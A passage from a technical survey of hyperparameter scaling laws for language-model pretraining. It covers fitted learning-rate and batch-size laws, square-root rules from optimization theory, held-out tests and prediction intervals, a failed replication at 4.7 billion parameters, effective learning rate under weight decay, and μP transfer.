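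A conditional law for the best learning rate at a given batch size also cannot be inverted to find the best batch size at a given learning rate. Doubling the batch size raises the best learning rate by a factor of 2^0.80 = 1.74. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the best batch size for a given learning rate directly, they found an exponent of 0.56, so doubling the learning rate raises the best batch size by a factor of only 1.47. Inverting the first law would give 2.4. The results differ because one law tracks the lowest loss across learning rates at each batch size, while the other tracks the lowest loss across batch sizes at each learning rate, and the two lines cross only at the joint optimum.

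### Square-root rules from optimization theory

Theory can explain some of these exponents. Adam divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so every step has roughly the same length, set by η. For optimizers with steps of fixed length and constant momentum, convergence proofs limit the average size of the gradient during training to an expression of the form

a/(η·S) + b·η + c/√B

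plus a term that disappears faster as the run gets longer. Here S = D/B is the number of steps, and a, b and c are constants for a given model. The first term is large if the steps are too few or too short to cover the distance to a good solution. The second is the error from steps that are too long, and the third is the noise left in each batch.

For a fixed batch size, the first two terms have their lowest sum at

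η = √(a/(b·S)) = √(a·B/(b·D))

The best rate therefore grows as the square root of the batch size and falls as the square root of the token budget. Putting this value back leaves 2·√(a·b·B/D) + c/√B. A larger batch raises the first part and lowers the second, and the sum is lowest at

B = c·√D/(2·√(a·b))

The best batch size grows as the square root of D. If the batch size follows this rule, the best learning rate falls as D^−0.25.

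The next table compares these exponents with measured ones. The learning-rate figures for Bergsma and colleagues come from solving the τ formula for η with λ held constant.

| | Rate with B, at fixed D | Rate with D, at fixed B | Batch with D | Rate with D, both free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 1 | −0.48 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.46 | +0.12 |

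The last column is the first times the third, plus the second. Theory correctly predicts that the best learning rate falls with D at a fixed batch size, and its square-root rule for batch size is within the range of measured values. But it underestimates how strongly the learning rate depends on batch size. This error is large enough to change the sign in the last column, so it is still uncertain whether the best learning rate rises or falls with D at the joint optimum. The +0.31 from Li and colleagues has the same sign as Ajroldi's result but is much larger.

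When noise dominates the gradient, a similar bound for plain gradient descent gives a best learning rate proportional to B/√D, which is very close to the formula that Bergsma's results imply. The bound does not predict a best batch size, because under it smaller batches are always at least as good, as in the theory Kaplan and colleagues used.

These bounds describe the worst case, so the settings that minimize a bound need not minimize the loss of a real model. The derivation also treats a, b and c as fixed, so it gives no exponent for model size, the exponent developers most need for extrapolation.

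Bergsma and colleagues also raise a practical objection to adjusting only the learning rate. When they increased it in step with the batch size, training became unstable above a certain rate and did not recover from the resulting spikes. Adjusting the weight decay instead gave a lower loss at six of eight batch sizes, although most of the differences near the optimal batch size were below 0.01. They therefore recommend scaling λ in proportion to B and leaving η unchanged. A learning-rate law fitted with constant weight decay no longer applies if a developer follows this advice.

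### Fitted laws in 2026 models

Developers now use such laws to set learning rates for runs far larger than those used to fit them. Roland and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 400 million parameters and used it for models of up to 5 billion, where it gave a learning rate of 0.00032. Zhou and colleagues used theirs to set the rate for mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion total parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. They also trained a model of each size with a rate transferred by their extended version of μP. At 4 billion parameters, after a final learning-rate decay, the model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for the model with the transferred rate.

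Reflection's own law led to a peak rate of 7.64 × 10⁻⁴ for Beam. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the published laws would have suggested very different rates:

| Law | Learning rate for Beam |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Porian and colleagues | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Roland and colleagues | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Charles and colleagues | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

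The comparison is loose, because Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, 50 times the ratio used to fit the laws that contain only N, and none of the five laws was fitted to a model of Beam's design. But the 18-fold spread shows why Reflection could not simply use an existing law.

Differences in validation text may also explain some of the differences between the studies' exponents. The AliceAI team found that its law depended strongly on the validation set, so the best settings for predicting one kind of text are not the best for another. The studies compared above all measured loss on different text. Charles and colleagues used C4, a collection of web pages. Ajroldi and colleagues used Nemotron-CC, a filtered web collection, and Zhou and colleagues used a mixture of web pages, books, academic papers, patents and code.

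The dependence is sometimes too weak to matter. Porian and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters only on RefinedWeb, applied them unchanged to OpenWebText2, and obtained nearly the same division of compute between model size and data. However, both datasets are web text, and the division of compute is less sensitive to tuning errors than the best settings are. AliceAI's result suggests that, before the sweep, developers should choose validation text that resembles the final model's intended use. A developer who borrows a published exponent can at least run one sweep with the intended data, schedule and optimizer to set the prefactor. This removes any constant factor due to units or schedule, but the prediction error from a wrong exponent still grows with every doubling of model size.

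## Testing a fit before relying on it

A regression always returns an exponent, and a close match to the fitted points is weak evidence that the law will hold for larger models. The developer can test the law without training any new models by removing the largest model size from the data, refitting the law to the rest, and comparing its prediction for the removed size with the known result.

### Leaving out the largest size

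For the data-parallel losses, a line through the six sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters predicts a loss of 2.306 at 2.4 billion. The trained model reached 2.326, so the prediction is 0.9% too low. The full fit gives the same error without refitting. If a point has residual e in the full fit, its error when left out is

e/(1 − h), where h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of points, and h, the leverage, measures how strongly a point pulls the line toward itself. At 2.4 billion parameters, h = 1/7 + 2.022²/13.157 = 0.454, so the error is 0.0086, and the full fit's residual of 0.0047 understates it by almost half.

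If a held-out model size was trained with several token budgets, all of its runs must be left out of the fit. *M3* (2026), a study of models trained on financial-market data, does this for five sizes with four budgets each. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, instead held out the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to the remaining runs in five public sets of language-model results, and the typical error on the held-out runs ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. The two largest errors came from runs that repeated their data and runs that used a schedule like Kaplan's.

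Charles and colleagues tested their DiLoCo laws at 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight copies of the model. They compared separate fits for each number of copies with a joint fit to all of them. The errors below are absolute differences between the logarithms of the predicted and best values.

| | Separate fits | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, average | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Learning rate, average | 0.30 | 0.19 |
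| Learning rate, range | 0.051 to 0.62 | 0.086 to 0.29 |
| Batch size, average | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An error of 0.30 means being off by a factor of 1.35, and 0.19 means a factor of 1.21. Charles and colleagues describe the separate fits as better for the learning rate, but by the errors in their table, the joint fit is better. The joint fit was closer with one and eight copies and further off with two and four, so its advantage could be luck.

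The learning-rate errors are about as large as noise alone would produce. Suppose each measured optimum is off by 0.25 in log η, which is roughly what the noise and flatness that Fong and colleagues measured imply for a √2 grid. If the power law held exactly, the average error at 2.4 billion parameters would be about 0.27 for the separate fits and 0.22 for the joint fit. The results are consistent with a power law up to that size, but a departure of 20% or 30% could easily have gone undetected.

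The loss errors are about ten times the seed noise. The published laws and losses also imply that all four separate fits predicted a loss that was too low, as the data-parallel line did. When the errors at the largest size all have the same sign, the true curve probably bends. The same-sign errors were a correct warning here, since the data-parallel line later missed the loss at 10 billion parameters by 3.3%.

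On the held-out OpenEuroLLM model, the predicted learning rate was off by an average of 37% and the predicted batch size by 22%, compared with the best runs. Compared with the smoothed optima, the average errors were 28% and 10%. Ajroldi and colleagues found that all the smoothed optima fell within the 95% prediction intervals. This is a fairly easy test, because the held-out model is only 1.7 times as large as the next largest. The results for different budgets are also not independent, because their runs branch off the same constant-rate runs.

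A held-out model size works as a test only once, because if a developer uses it to choose between formulas, the chosen formula will look better than it is. *Small-Scale Experiments* avoids this by fitting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, comparing methods on models of 67 to 134 million, and keeping the 268 million size for the final test.

That study also shows that poor tuning can make a sound law fail. With 4 or 16 random hyperparameter settings per size, the losses followed no visible law. With 64 settings the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. A developer whose law fails should therefore check the tuning before changing the formula.

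### Computing a prediction interval

For a size that nobody has trained yet, the regression gives an estimate of its own uncertainty. The standard error of the fitted line at x is

s·√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter of the points around the line, the square root of Σ(residuals²)/(n − 2). For the seven DiLoCo sizes, x̄ is 19.576 and the sum of squares is 13.157. At 10 billion parameters, x = ln N is 23.026, which is 3.450 above the average, so the standard error is

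s·√(0.143 + 3.450²/13.157) = 1.02·s

Suppose the best learning rates scatter around their line by 0.3 in log η. The standard error is then 0.307, a factor of 1.36 either way. The data-parallel law predicts a rate of 0.000105, so the true value should fall between 0.000078 and 0.000143 about two times in three. For a 95% interval, the standard error must be multiplied by 2.57, the value of Student's t for five degrees of freedom, which gives a factor of 2.2 either way. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because seven points give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

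A new sweep at 10 billion parameters would have its own measurement error, so to predict its result, the developer adds 1 to the sum under the square root. The last two columns of the table give 95% intervals for s = 0.3, as factors by which the estimate is multiplied and divided.

| Model size | Standard error of the line | Interval for the line | Interval for a new sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | 0.67·s | 1.7 | 2.5 |
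| 4 billion | 0.79·s | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 billion | 1.02·s | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 billion | 1.63·s | 3.5 | 4.4 |

If the scatter is only measurement error, the narrower interval is the right one for choosing a learning rate. Deciding whether a measured optimum contradicts the law still requires the wider interval.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast interval as the logarithmic distance from the fitted runs grows. The interval is also valid only if the formula is correct. The seven data-parallel losses scatter around their fitted line by only 0.0047 in ln L, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 1.986 to 2.056 for a model with 10 billion parameters. When that model was trained, its loss was 2.090, five standard errors above the prediction. At 4 billion parameters, the observed loss was inside the interval for that size. A prediction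 interval is therefore worth computing only after checking that the residuals show no trend.

A formula with a loss floor needs a more general calculation. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) combines the uncertainties of all the fitted constants, weighting each by how much the prediction changes when that constant changes. It then multiplies the resulting standard error by Student's t, as above.

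Many studies use the bootstrap instead, but it works poorly with seven sizes. If the developer redraws the sizes at random, about one sample in ten contains neither the smallest nor the largest model, and its slope is very uncertain. Another version, used in *M3*, keeps all the sizes and shuffles the residuals, but residuals are smaller than the true errors because the line was fitted to those same points. In the learning-rate example, shuffling residuals would give a 95% factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.2.

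Either bootstrap shows how much the fitted curve could vary, but the error in predicting a new run can be larger. Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from the errors on runs kept out of the fit. This does not require normally distributed noise, but it assumes that the new run resembles those runs, which may not be true for a much larger model.

### Training a larger model with neighboring settings

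A stronger test is to train a model larger than any in the fit. One run with the predicted settings measures the model's loss but doesn't show whether another learning rate would have done better, so the developer also trains with half and double the predicted rate. On the curve Fong and colleagues measured, a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.009, three times the seed noise, so three runs are usually enough to reveal a large error. If the lowest loss is at either end of the sweep, the developer needs to add another run on that side.

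Under D = 20N, a test model one third the size of the final one takes a ninth of the compute, so three such runs take a third of the final run's compute.

Charles and colleagues did not try neighboring settings at 4 and 10 billion parameters, but their separate and joint fits gave two sets of settings for each DiLoCo model. The learning rates in the table come from the published laws and are in units of 10⁻⁵.

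| Copies and size | Rate, separate fit | Loss | Rate, joint fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 4 billion | 6.3 | 2.229 | 7.4 | 2.219 |
| 1 copy, 10 billion | 2.6 | 2.103 | 3.3 | 2.086 |
| 2 copies, 4 billion | 12.9 | 2.218 | 9.1 | 2.220 |
| 2 copies, 10 billion | 6.3 | 2.083 | 4.1 | 2.086 |
| 4 copies, 4 billion | 12.0 | 2.232 | 11.2 | 2.230 |
| 4 copies, 10 billion | 5.8 | 2.098 | 5.0 | 2.096 |

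With two and four copies, the choice of fit changed the loss by no more than 0.003, which is within the noise. With one copy, the joint fit gave a lower loss, by 0.010 and 0.017. These gaps are surprisingly large, because the two learning rates at 10 billion differ by only 25%, which should change the loss by about 0.001 near the optimum.

One explanation is that both learning rates were far too low, in the range where loss changes steeply with the rate. In all four comparisons with one or two copies, the higher rate gave the lower loss. With four copies, the higher rate did slightly worse, but the rates there differed by less than 20%. The batch sizes also differed between the fits, and a spike in one run could have raised its loss. A third run at twice the joint fit's rate would have tested this explanation.

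### A replication that failed at 4.7 billion parameters

Lucas Lingle tried to reproduce the hyperparameter laws of Li and colleagues, known as the Step Law, with a finer grid than in the earlier attempt. Lingle tested five model sizes from 46 million to 2.9 billion parameters and four token budgets from 128 million to 1.02 billion. Each combination was run with 91 pairs of learning rate and batch size, for more than 1,800 runs in total. Regression on the 20 best runs gives a batch size proportional to D^0.56 and a learning rate proportional to N^−0.49·D^0.24. Li and colleagues had found exponents on D of 0.57 for batch size and 0.31 for learning rate, so the replication seemed to have roughly worked.

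The law then failed on a larger model. In lucaslingle's sweep of a 4.7-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, the best learning rate was 0.00024. The law predicted about 0.0009, roughly four times as high. Noise in the 20 optima cannot explain the difference, because the best rate fell well below the 95% prediction interval of about 0.0006 to 0.0017. The sweep is only weak evidence about the batch-size law, since it used a single batch size, close to the predicted one.

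Most of the extrapolation was in data. The test model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit, but it trained on 98 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.24, the extra tokens alone triple the predicted learning rate. If the exponent for model size is right, the measured optimum implies a data exponent of about −0.06 beyond one billion tokens. The small runs already suggested that the data exponent was falling, since the best rate grew roughly as D^0.35 for the two smallest models but only as D^0.17 for the three largest.

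Lingle tried several repairs:

- Interpolating between grid points moved the predicted rate to 0.001, slightly further from the measured one, as Lingle reports.
- A new set of 1,456 small models used different text, a different form of weight decay and extra normalization in the attention layers. The resulting law predicted about 0.0004. When lucaslingle tested four rates at 4.7 billion parameters, the loss began to rise partway through training at all but the lowest, 0.00012. The best rate was therefore at the edge of the sweep or below it, so the prediction was again too high by a factor of at least three or four.
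- With still more normalization layers, the predicted rate was 0.001. lucaslingle estimated that this was ten times too high, but assumed the true optimum instead of measuring it.

Removing the trainable scale factors from the normalization layers was the repair that worked. With them removed, lucaslingle used a law fitted to models of at most 368 million parameters to predict a best learning rate of about 0.0003 at 4.7 billion parameters. In a sweep of ten rates at that size, the loss was lowest at 0.00024, about 20% below the prediction. The best rate at that size had been the same with the scale factors in place, so removing them mainly changed the trend among the small models.

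This success is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first attempt. Lingle had already seen other versions fail at the same test point and used those failures to choose the next design. A different model size or token budget would provide a fresh test.

### Judging an error by the loss it costs

The importance of a 37% error in the learning rate depends on how much it raises the loss. The table gives estimates of this rise for the predictions above, using the parabola near the optimum and the curvature k of about 0.019 from Fong and colleagues. The estimates for the two averages use the mean of the squared errors.

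| Prediction | Error in learning rate | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, joint fit, average | factor of 1.21 | 0.001 |
| DiLoCo, separate fits, average | factor of 1.35 | 0.003 |
| DiLoCo, separate fit, eight copies | factor of 1.86 | 0.007 |
| Lingle's original law | factor of 4 | 0.04 |

By this measure, the average DiLoCo errors are no larger than the seed noise. The 37% error in the OpenEuroLLM test would raise the loss by between 0.002 and 0.004, depending on whether the predicted learning rate was too high or too low.

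Li and colleagues measure accuracy by loss, and their predicted settings came within 0.094% of the best loss from an exhaustive search. At a loss of 2.5, the difference is 0.0024, about what the parabola gives for a learning rate off by a factor of 1.4. A 0.094% error in loss and a 37% error in learning rate can therefore describe equally good predictions. Some studies also convert the loss difference into the extra compute needed to eliminate it.

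The value of k may not hold for larger models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the share of random settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If this trend continues, errors in the settings will raise the loss less as models grow. Lingle's 4.7-billion-parameter runs suggest the opposite, because their loss began to rise during training at learning rates only two to eight times the best one tried. A parabola fitted near the optimum does not predict this rise. Training a model of the target size with neighboring settings shows how much an error raises the loss at that size, and whether a learning rate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low.

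### How many sizes, and what accuracy to expect

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 loss laws to them. It held out the largest model in each family and predicted that model's loss from the smaller ones. The paper recommends fitting to at least five model sizes and found that adding more sizes often helped, even when the new models were small.

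The prediction interval is another reason to use at least five model sizes. Three sizes leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7. It falls to 3.2 with five sizes and 2.6 with seven, and adding more reduces it only slowly.

One unusual model can spoil a fit. In the Pythia family, including the 2.8-billion-parameter model made some predictions worse, although it was closer in size to the target. Choshen and colleagues could not detect such models by cross-validation, which leaves out each of the smaller models in turn. They suggest using extra compute to train models of more sizes instead of repeating the same size with new seeds, since more sizes average out the noise and also add information about the trend.

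One study found that the error in predicting a larger model's loss is typically about 4% at best, and that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still be useful for choosing between very different designs. For comparison, assuming that the largest model does no better than the best smaller one gives an average error of 18%. When the study borrowed the model-size term from another model family, the error was below 1% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model predicted from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints, but 37% for OPT when extrapolating from 8.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

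A developer with a carefully tuned series should expect an error below 4%. Choshen and colleagues based that figure partly on reports that the loss can vary by up to 3.5% between random seeds, but the variation in the sweeps by Fong and by Ajroldi is about 0.1%. Choshen and colleagues also used data from many projects that did not tune their models for this purpose. On the held-out OpenEuroLLM model, even the less accurate of the two loss formulas had a typical error below 1%. A 4% error would also hide most of the differences developers care about, since even the data-parallel line's smaller error at 10 billion parameters was equivalent to about half of the run's compute.

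## Where the best learning rate stops following a straight line

The learning-rate laws described so far are straight lines on a log-log plot. Lingle's original law predicted a rate about four times too high for a longer run. Yang and colleagues found that a line fitted to small runs gave rates that were too low for large ones, because the best learning rate fell more and more slowly as their models and token budgets grew. They attribute the bend to how the weights change length during training.

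### The bend in the sweeps

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of six sizes, from 22 to 707 million parameters, on web text. All the models have 12 layers and differ only in width. They trained each model with at least nine learning rates, spaced a factor of two apart. They used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with a 1,000-step warmup and a 5,000-step decay, to get final losses for budgets from 5 to 100 billion tokens. Every run used a batch size of 524,288 tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, so the best learning rates are conditional on those values.

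They located each optimum by fitting a cubic polynomial in log η instead of a parabola, because the loss rose faster below the best rate than above it. They then fitted straight lines to the best rates for budgets between 20 and 40 billion tokens, and to those for the two smallest models. In both cases, the best rates at larger scales lay above the extended line.

The trend was much straighter for the effective learning rate, the distance that the direction of the weights moves in one step:

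η_eff = ‖ŵ_new − ŵ_old‖, where ŵ = w/‖w‖

Here w is a weight matrix treated as one long vector, and ‖w‖ is its length. They averaged this quantity over the steps of a run and over all weights except the embeddings.

Part of the bend across model sizes may come from how the parameters were counted. Judging by the layer dimensions, N includes the embedding table, which holds 58% of the parameters in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 therefore multiplies N by 2.8, while doubling it from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies N by 3.5. Even if every doubling of width lowered the best learning rate by the same factor, the plot of that rate against N would bend upward.

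### What a wrong learning rate costs

Yang and colleagues measure the error in a predicted learning rate by the extra compute needed to make up for it. They fit a curve of the form L₀ + A·D^−γ to the validation loss of a run with the predicted rate, then extrapolate it to find how many more tokens, D_extra, the run would need to match the loss with the best rate. They divide the extra compute, 6·N·D_extra, by the compute of the target run, 6·N·D. For a target of 100 billion tokens, an extra compute ratio of 7.9% means 7.9 billion more tokens.

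They compared two ways to collect data for the fit within the same compute budget. One trains smaller models on the full number of tokens, and the other trains the full-size model on fewer tokens. For the target of 707 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, 21% of the target run's compute is enough to train models of 22 and 124 million parameters on all 100 billion tokens, or the full-size model on 5 and 15.6 billion tokens.

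| Budget | Quantity extrapolated | Extrapolated across | Loss above the best | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | η | data | 0.0066 | 17.0% |
| 13% | η_eff | data | 0.0005 | 1.2% |
| 21% | η | model size | 0.0030 | 7.9% |
| 21% | η | data | 0.0033 | 8.7% |
| 21% | η_eff | model size | 0.0011 | 2.2% |
| 21% | η_eff | data | 0.0005 | 1.3% |
| 38% | η | model size | 0.0005 | 1.5% |
| 38% | η | data | 0.0004 | 1.2% |
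| 38% | η_eff | model size | 0.0005 | 1.1% |
| 38% | η_eff | data | 0.0003 | 0.7% |

At a 21% budget, most of the improvement came from using the effective learning rate. Extrapolating η across data instead of model size made the result slightly worse for this target, although it gave better predictions on average over targets from 50 to 100 billion tokens. At a 38% budget, all four methods did well. Differences of a few tenths of a percent in the extra compute ratio mean little, because two predictions with practically the same loss gap, 0.00054, had ratios of 1.1% and 1.5%.

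The size of the underlying error depends on the base of the logarithms. If the base is 2, as in the study's grid of learning rates, the learning rate extrapolated across model size at the 21% budget was 32% too low. Base 2 is more likely because it gives a curvature k of about 0.021, close to the 0.019 from other studies.

The budget counts one run for each model size or token count in the fit, but finding the best learning rate for each one takes a whole sweep. With nine learning rates, a 21% budget grows to almost the compute of two full target runs, or somewhat less where runs share checkpoints. This is much less than nine full runs but too much for a model that a developer can train only once.

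### The proposed explanation

The argument starts from normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a transformer to a standard size. For most weight matrices, normalization cancels any change in overall scale, so doubling every weight leaves the loss unchanged. Only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. If W is the length of the weights and U the length of Adam's update before multiplication by η, then

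η_eff ≈ η·U/W

With Adam, U stays roughly constant, but W changes during training. The updates make the weights longer, while weight decay shrinks them by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step. After t steps at a constant rate, the length is given by

W² ≈ W_∞²·(1 − e^(−2ηλt)) + W₀²·e^(−2ηλt)

where W₀ is the starting length and W_∞ the equilibrium length, at which growth and shrinkage balance. The equilibrium length is proportional to √(η/λ).

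The weights approach this length over about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With λ = 0.1, that is 5,120 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 but 327,680 steps at 0.000015, the lowest rate in the grid. The longest runs had about 190,000 steps.

Long before equilibrium, W is still close to W₀, so η_eff is proportional to η. At equilibrium, W is proportional to √η, so η_eff is also proportional to √η. If a longer run needs half the effective learning rate, the developer must divide η by four if the run is at equilibrium, but only by two if it is still far from equilibrium. If longer runs with lower learning rates spend more of their time before equilibrium, the best η falls more slowly as runs get longer, and a line fitted to shorter runs predicts too low a learning rate for longer ones.

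The length of the weights gives another way to describe the same effect. At a low learning rate, the weights start out longer than their equilibrium length, so each step turns them less than it would at equilibrium. A higher learning rate makes up for this and also brings the weights to equilibrium sooner.

### Testing the explanation

Yang and colleagues first tested whether the effective learning rate determines the loss. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, and at high learning rates their length becomes proportional to η. The effective learning rate then no longer depends on η, so if the effective rate determines the loss, different high rates should give similar losses. Models of 64 million parameters trained with Adam and no weight decay did reach similar losses at different high rates.

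The second test used AdamH, an optimizer that sets the effective learning rate directly. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced a wrapper called Hyperball that can be put around any optimizer, and AdamH is its version for Adam. Each step has two parts:

1. Scale Adam's update to length R, the starting length of the weight matrix, and subtract η times the result from the weights.
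2. Rescale the weights to length R.

AdamH keeps the length of the weights fixed, so there is no equilibrium to wait for, and η is almost exactly the effective learning rate. Yang and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models with AdamH and found that log η_eff fell in a nearly perfect straight line as log D increased. With small budgets, extrapolation also required much less extra compute than with AdamW.

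Those runs used only one model size. Wen and colleagues varied depth and width while keeping the budget at 10 billion tokens. When they increased the depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 3 with AdamW but only 1.4 with AdamH. With AdamH, it also changed by only 1.4 across widths. They tested learning rates a factor of √2 apart, so a change of 1.4 is one grid step.

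*HyperTransfer* (2026), which converts settings between the two kinds of optimizer, provides further support. On a network whose loss depends only on the direction of the weights, AdamH with converted settings closely followed AdamW's loss throughout training, and converting from AdamH to AdamW also worked. Wen and colleagues point out that real language models meet this condition only approximately.

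### Doubts and limits

These tests support the effective learning rate as the better quantity to extrapolate, but give less support to slow equilibrium as the cause of the bend. The time to equilibrium grows as 1/η, while the length of the run grows in proportion to D. If the best rate falls more slowly than 1/D, the phase before equilibrium takes up a smaller share of longer runs, so slow equilibrium does not obviously predict a bend. Other studies with a fixed batch size found this slower fall. For example, Ajroldi and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.25.

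The loss gaps also suggest that even the largest run was close to equilibrium. Near that run's best learning rate, the loss rose about three times as fast with the squared error in log η_eff as with the squared error in log η. A 1% change in η therefore changed the effective rate η_eff by about 0.57%, compared with 0.5% at equilibrium and 1% well before it.

The fixed decay of 5,000 steps is another possible cause. It covers about half of the 5-billion-token run but less than 3% of the 100-billion-token one. A longer decay favors a higher peak rate, so the best rates for short runs may be inflated, which would make the early part of the trend too steep. But the AdamH runs had the same decay and showed no bend, so the decay is probably not the main cause. Runs with the decay set to a constant share of the steps would settle the question.

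Yang and colleagues tested one architecture on one data set, with models of up to 707 million parameters. They also kept weight decay fixed, although in their theory it determines how long the weights take to reach equilibrium. Charles and colleagues probably used too little weight decay for the weights to come near equilibrium at any model size. If so, the change of regime could not have occurred in their experiments. However, their single-copy DiLoCo models with 4 and 10 billion parameters did better with the higher of two predicted learning rates, as one would expect from an upward bend.

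### A power law that levels off for small models

A different departure from a straight line appears among very small models. Ferbach and colleagues replaced the pure power law with

η = a·(b + N)^d

where d is negative and N excludes embeddings. A pure power law predicts ever higher rates as N approaches zero, but here the rate levels off at a·b^d. The local slope on a log-log plot is d·N/(b + N), so the curve is nearly flat when N is much smaller than b and approaches a straight line with slope d when N is much larger.

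For AdamW with 65,536 tokens per batch, they obtained

η = 12.8·(16,700 + N)^−0.515

The smallest model in the fit had 7 million parameters, so b changes its predicted rate by only about 0.1%, and a pure power law would have fit the data equally well. With 16 times as many tokens per batch, b rose to 15.8 million and d became −0.464. A straight line through the second law's values at 7 and 70 million parameters would have a slope of −0.27 and would predict a rate 1.8 times too high at 2.4 billion parameters.

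The leveling-off therefore causes the opposite error to the one Yang and colleagues found, and adding b to the formula cannot reproduce their bend. A simpler remedy is to leave the smallest models out of the fit. Ferbach and colleagues did this for a second, deeper architecture, where models below 100 million parameters did not follow the trend. The AdamW exponent for that architecture was −0.873, so switching architectures changed the exponent far more than adding b did in the first fit.

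The estimated uncertainty is too small. At 2.4 billion parameters, the bootstrap gave a 95% interval of only ±0.7% around the predicted best learning rate of 0.00019, although the learning rates in the sweeps were 25% apart and the loss is flat near the optimum.

### Rescaling the network so that the best rate stays constant

Maximal update parameterization (μP) is meant to remove the best learning rate's trend with model width instead of fitting it. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) derives the μP rules for Adam from how a layer sums its inputs.

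In a layer with n inputs, each output is a sum of n products of an input and a weight. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the outputs at a constant size. But the updates are computed from the same inputs, so their contributions tend to have the same sign, and a step of size η on every weight changes the output by roughly η·n. To keep that change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

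μP applies this rule to the hidden and output layers but leaves the learning rate of the input embeddings unchanged. It also makes the starting weights of the output layer smaller and adjusts the scaling inside attention. A single learning rate for the whole network cannot do the same job, since a rate low enough for the hidden layers of a wide model would be too low for its embeddings.

In a small image classifier with the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten when the width increased from 256 to 8,192, but under μP it stayed the same. *Tensor Programs V* also reports tuning a 40-million-parameter model and copying its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run. The final run reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings. The retrained model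 used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision, so μP may not explain the whole difference.

The theory covers only width. *Tensor Programs V* offers experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length, and lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. Later work found that the best learning rate does depend on training length. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that with a fixed batch size, the best rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) describes the best rate under μP as transferring between model sizes only when the number of steps is fixed. Under D = 20N with a fixed batch size, a model ten times as large trains for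 ten times as many steps, so by the square-root relation its best rate would be about 3.2 times lower, even with μP.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct for this by multiplying both η and λ by √(m_B/m_D), where m_B and m_D are the factors by which the batch size and the token budget grow. They also adjust Adam's averaging constants. They used these rules to transfer settings from a 50-million-parameter model to a run with about 600 times the compute. Because λ falls with η, the time to equilibrium stays the same fraction of the run, which removes the change of regime in Yang's explanation. They tested the rules only with a cosine schedule and one data set.

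Weight decay also affects transfer across width. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly updates line up with a layer's inputs in Llama-style models. μP's assumption about this alignment held only briefly at the start of training. After that, narrow and wide models needed steps of about the same size relative to their weights. At equilibrium this relative size is proportional to √(ηλ), so when μP divides the learning rate η by the increase in width, the weight decay λ must rise by the same factor to keep the relative size constant. In models of up to one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the best learning rate transferred well only with this adjustment. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP works mainly as an extra warmup, and that a longer ordinary warmup provides most of its benefit.

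The optimizer also affects how much the best learning rate shifts with width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found a larger shift under μP for Muon, an optimizer that processes each weight matrix as a whole, than for Adam. In a GPT-2 model, the loss varied little enough with learning rate that the transferred rate was still nearly optimal.

Fitting a power law can also work better than transferring a rate. Zhou and colleagues found that their fitted learning rate gave better test scores than an extended version of μP at both 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Tuning separate rates for the embeddings, hidden layers and output layer brought no clear gain over a single fitted rate, although μP is meant to prevent imbalances between layers. But they describe keeping weight decay proportional to the learning rate. If they did so across widths, they did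 the opposite of what Kosson and colleagues found necessary, and the comparison may understate what μP can do.

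## What a fitted loss law says about future models

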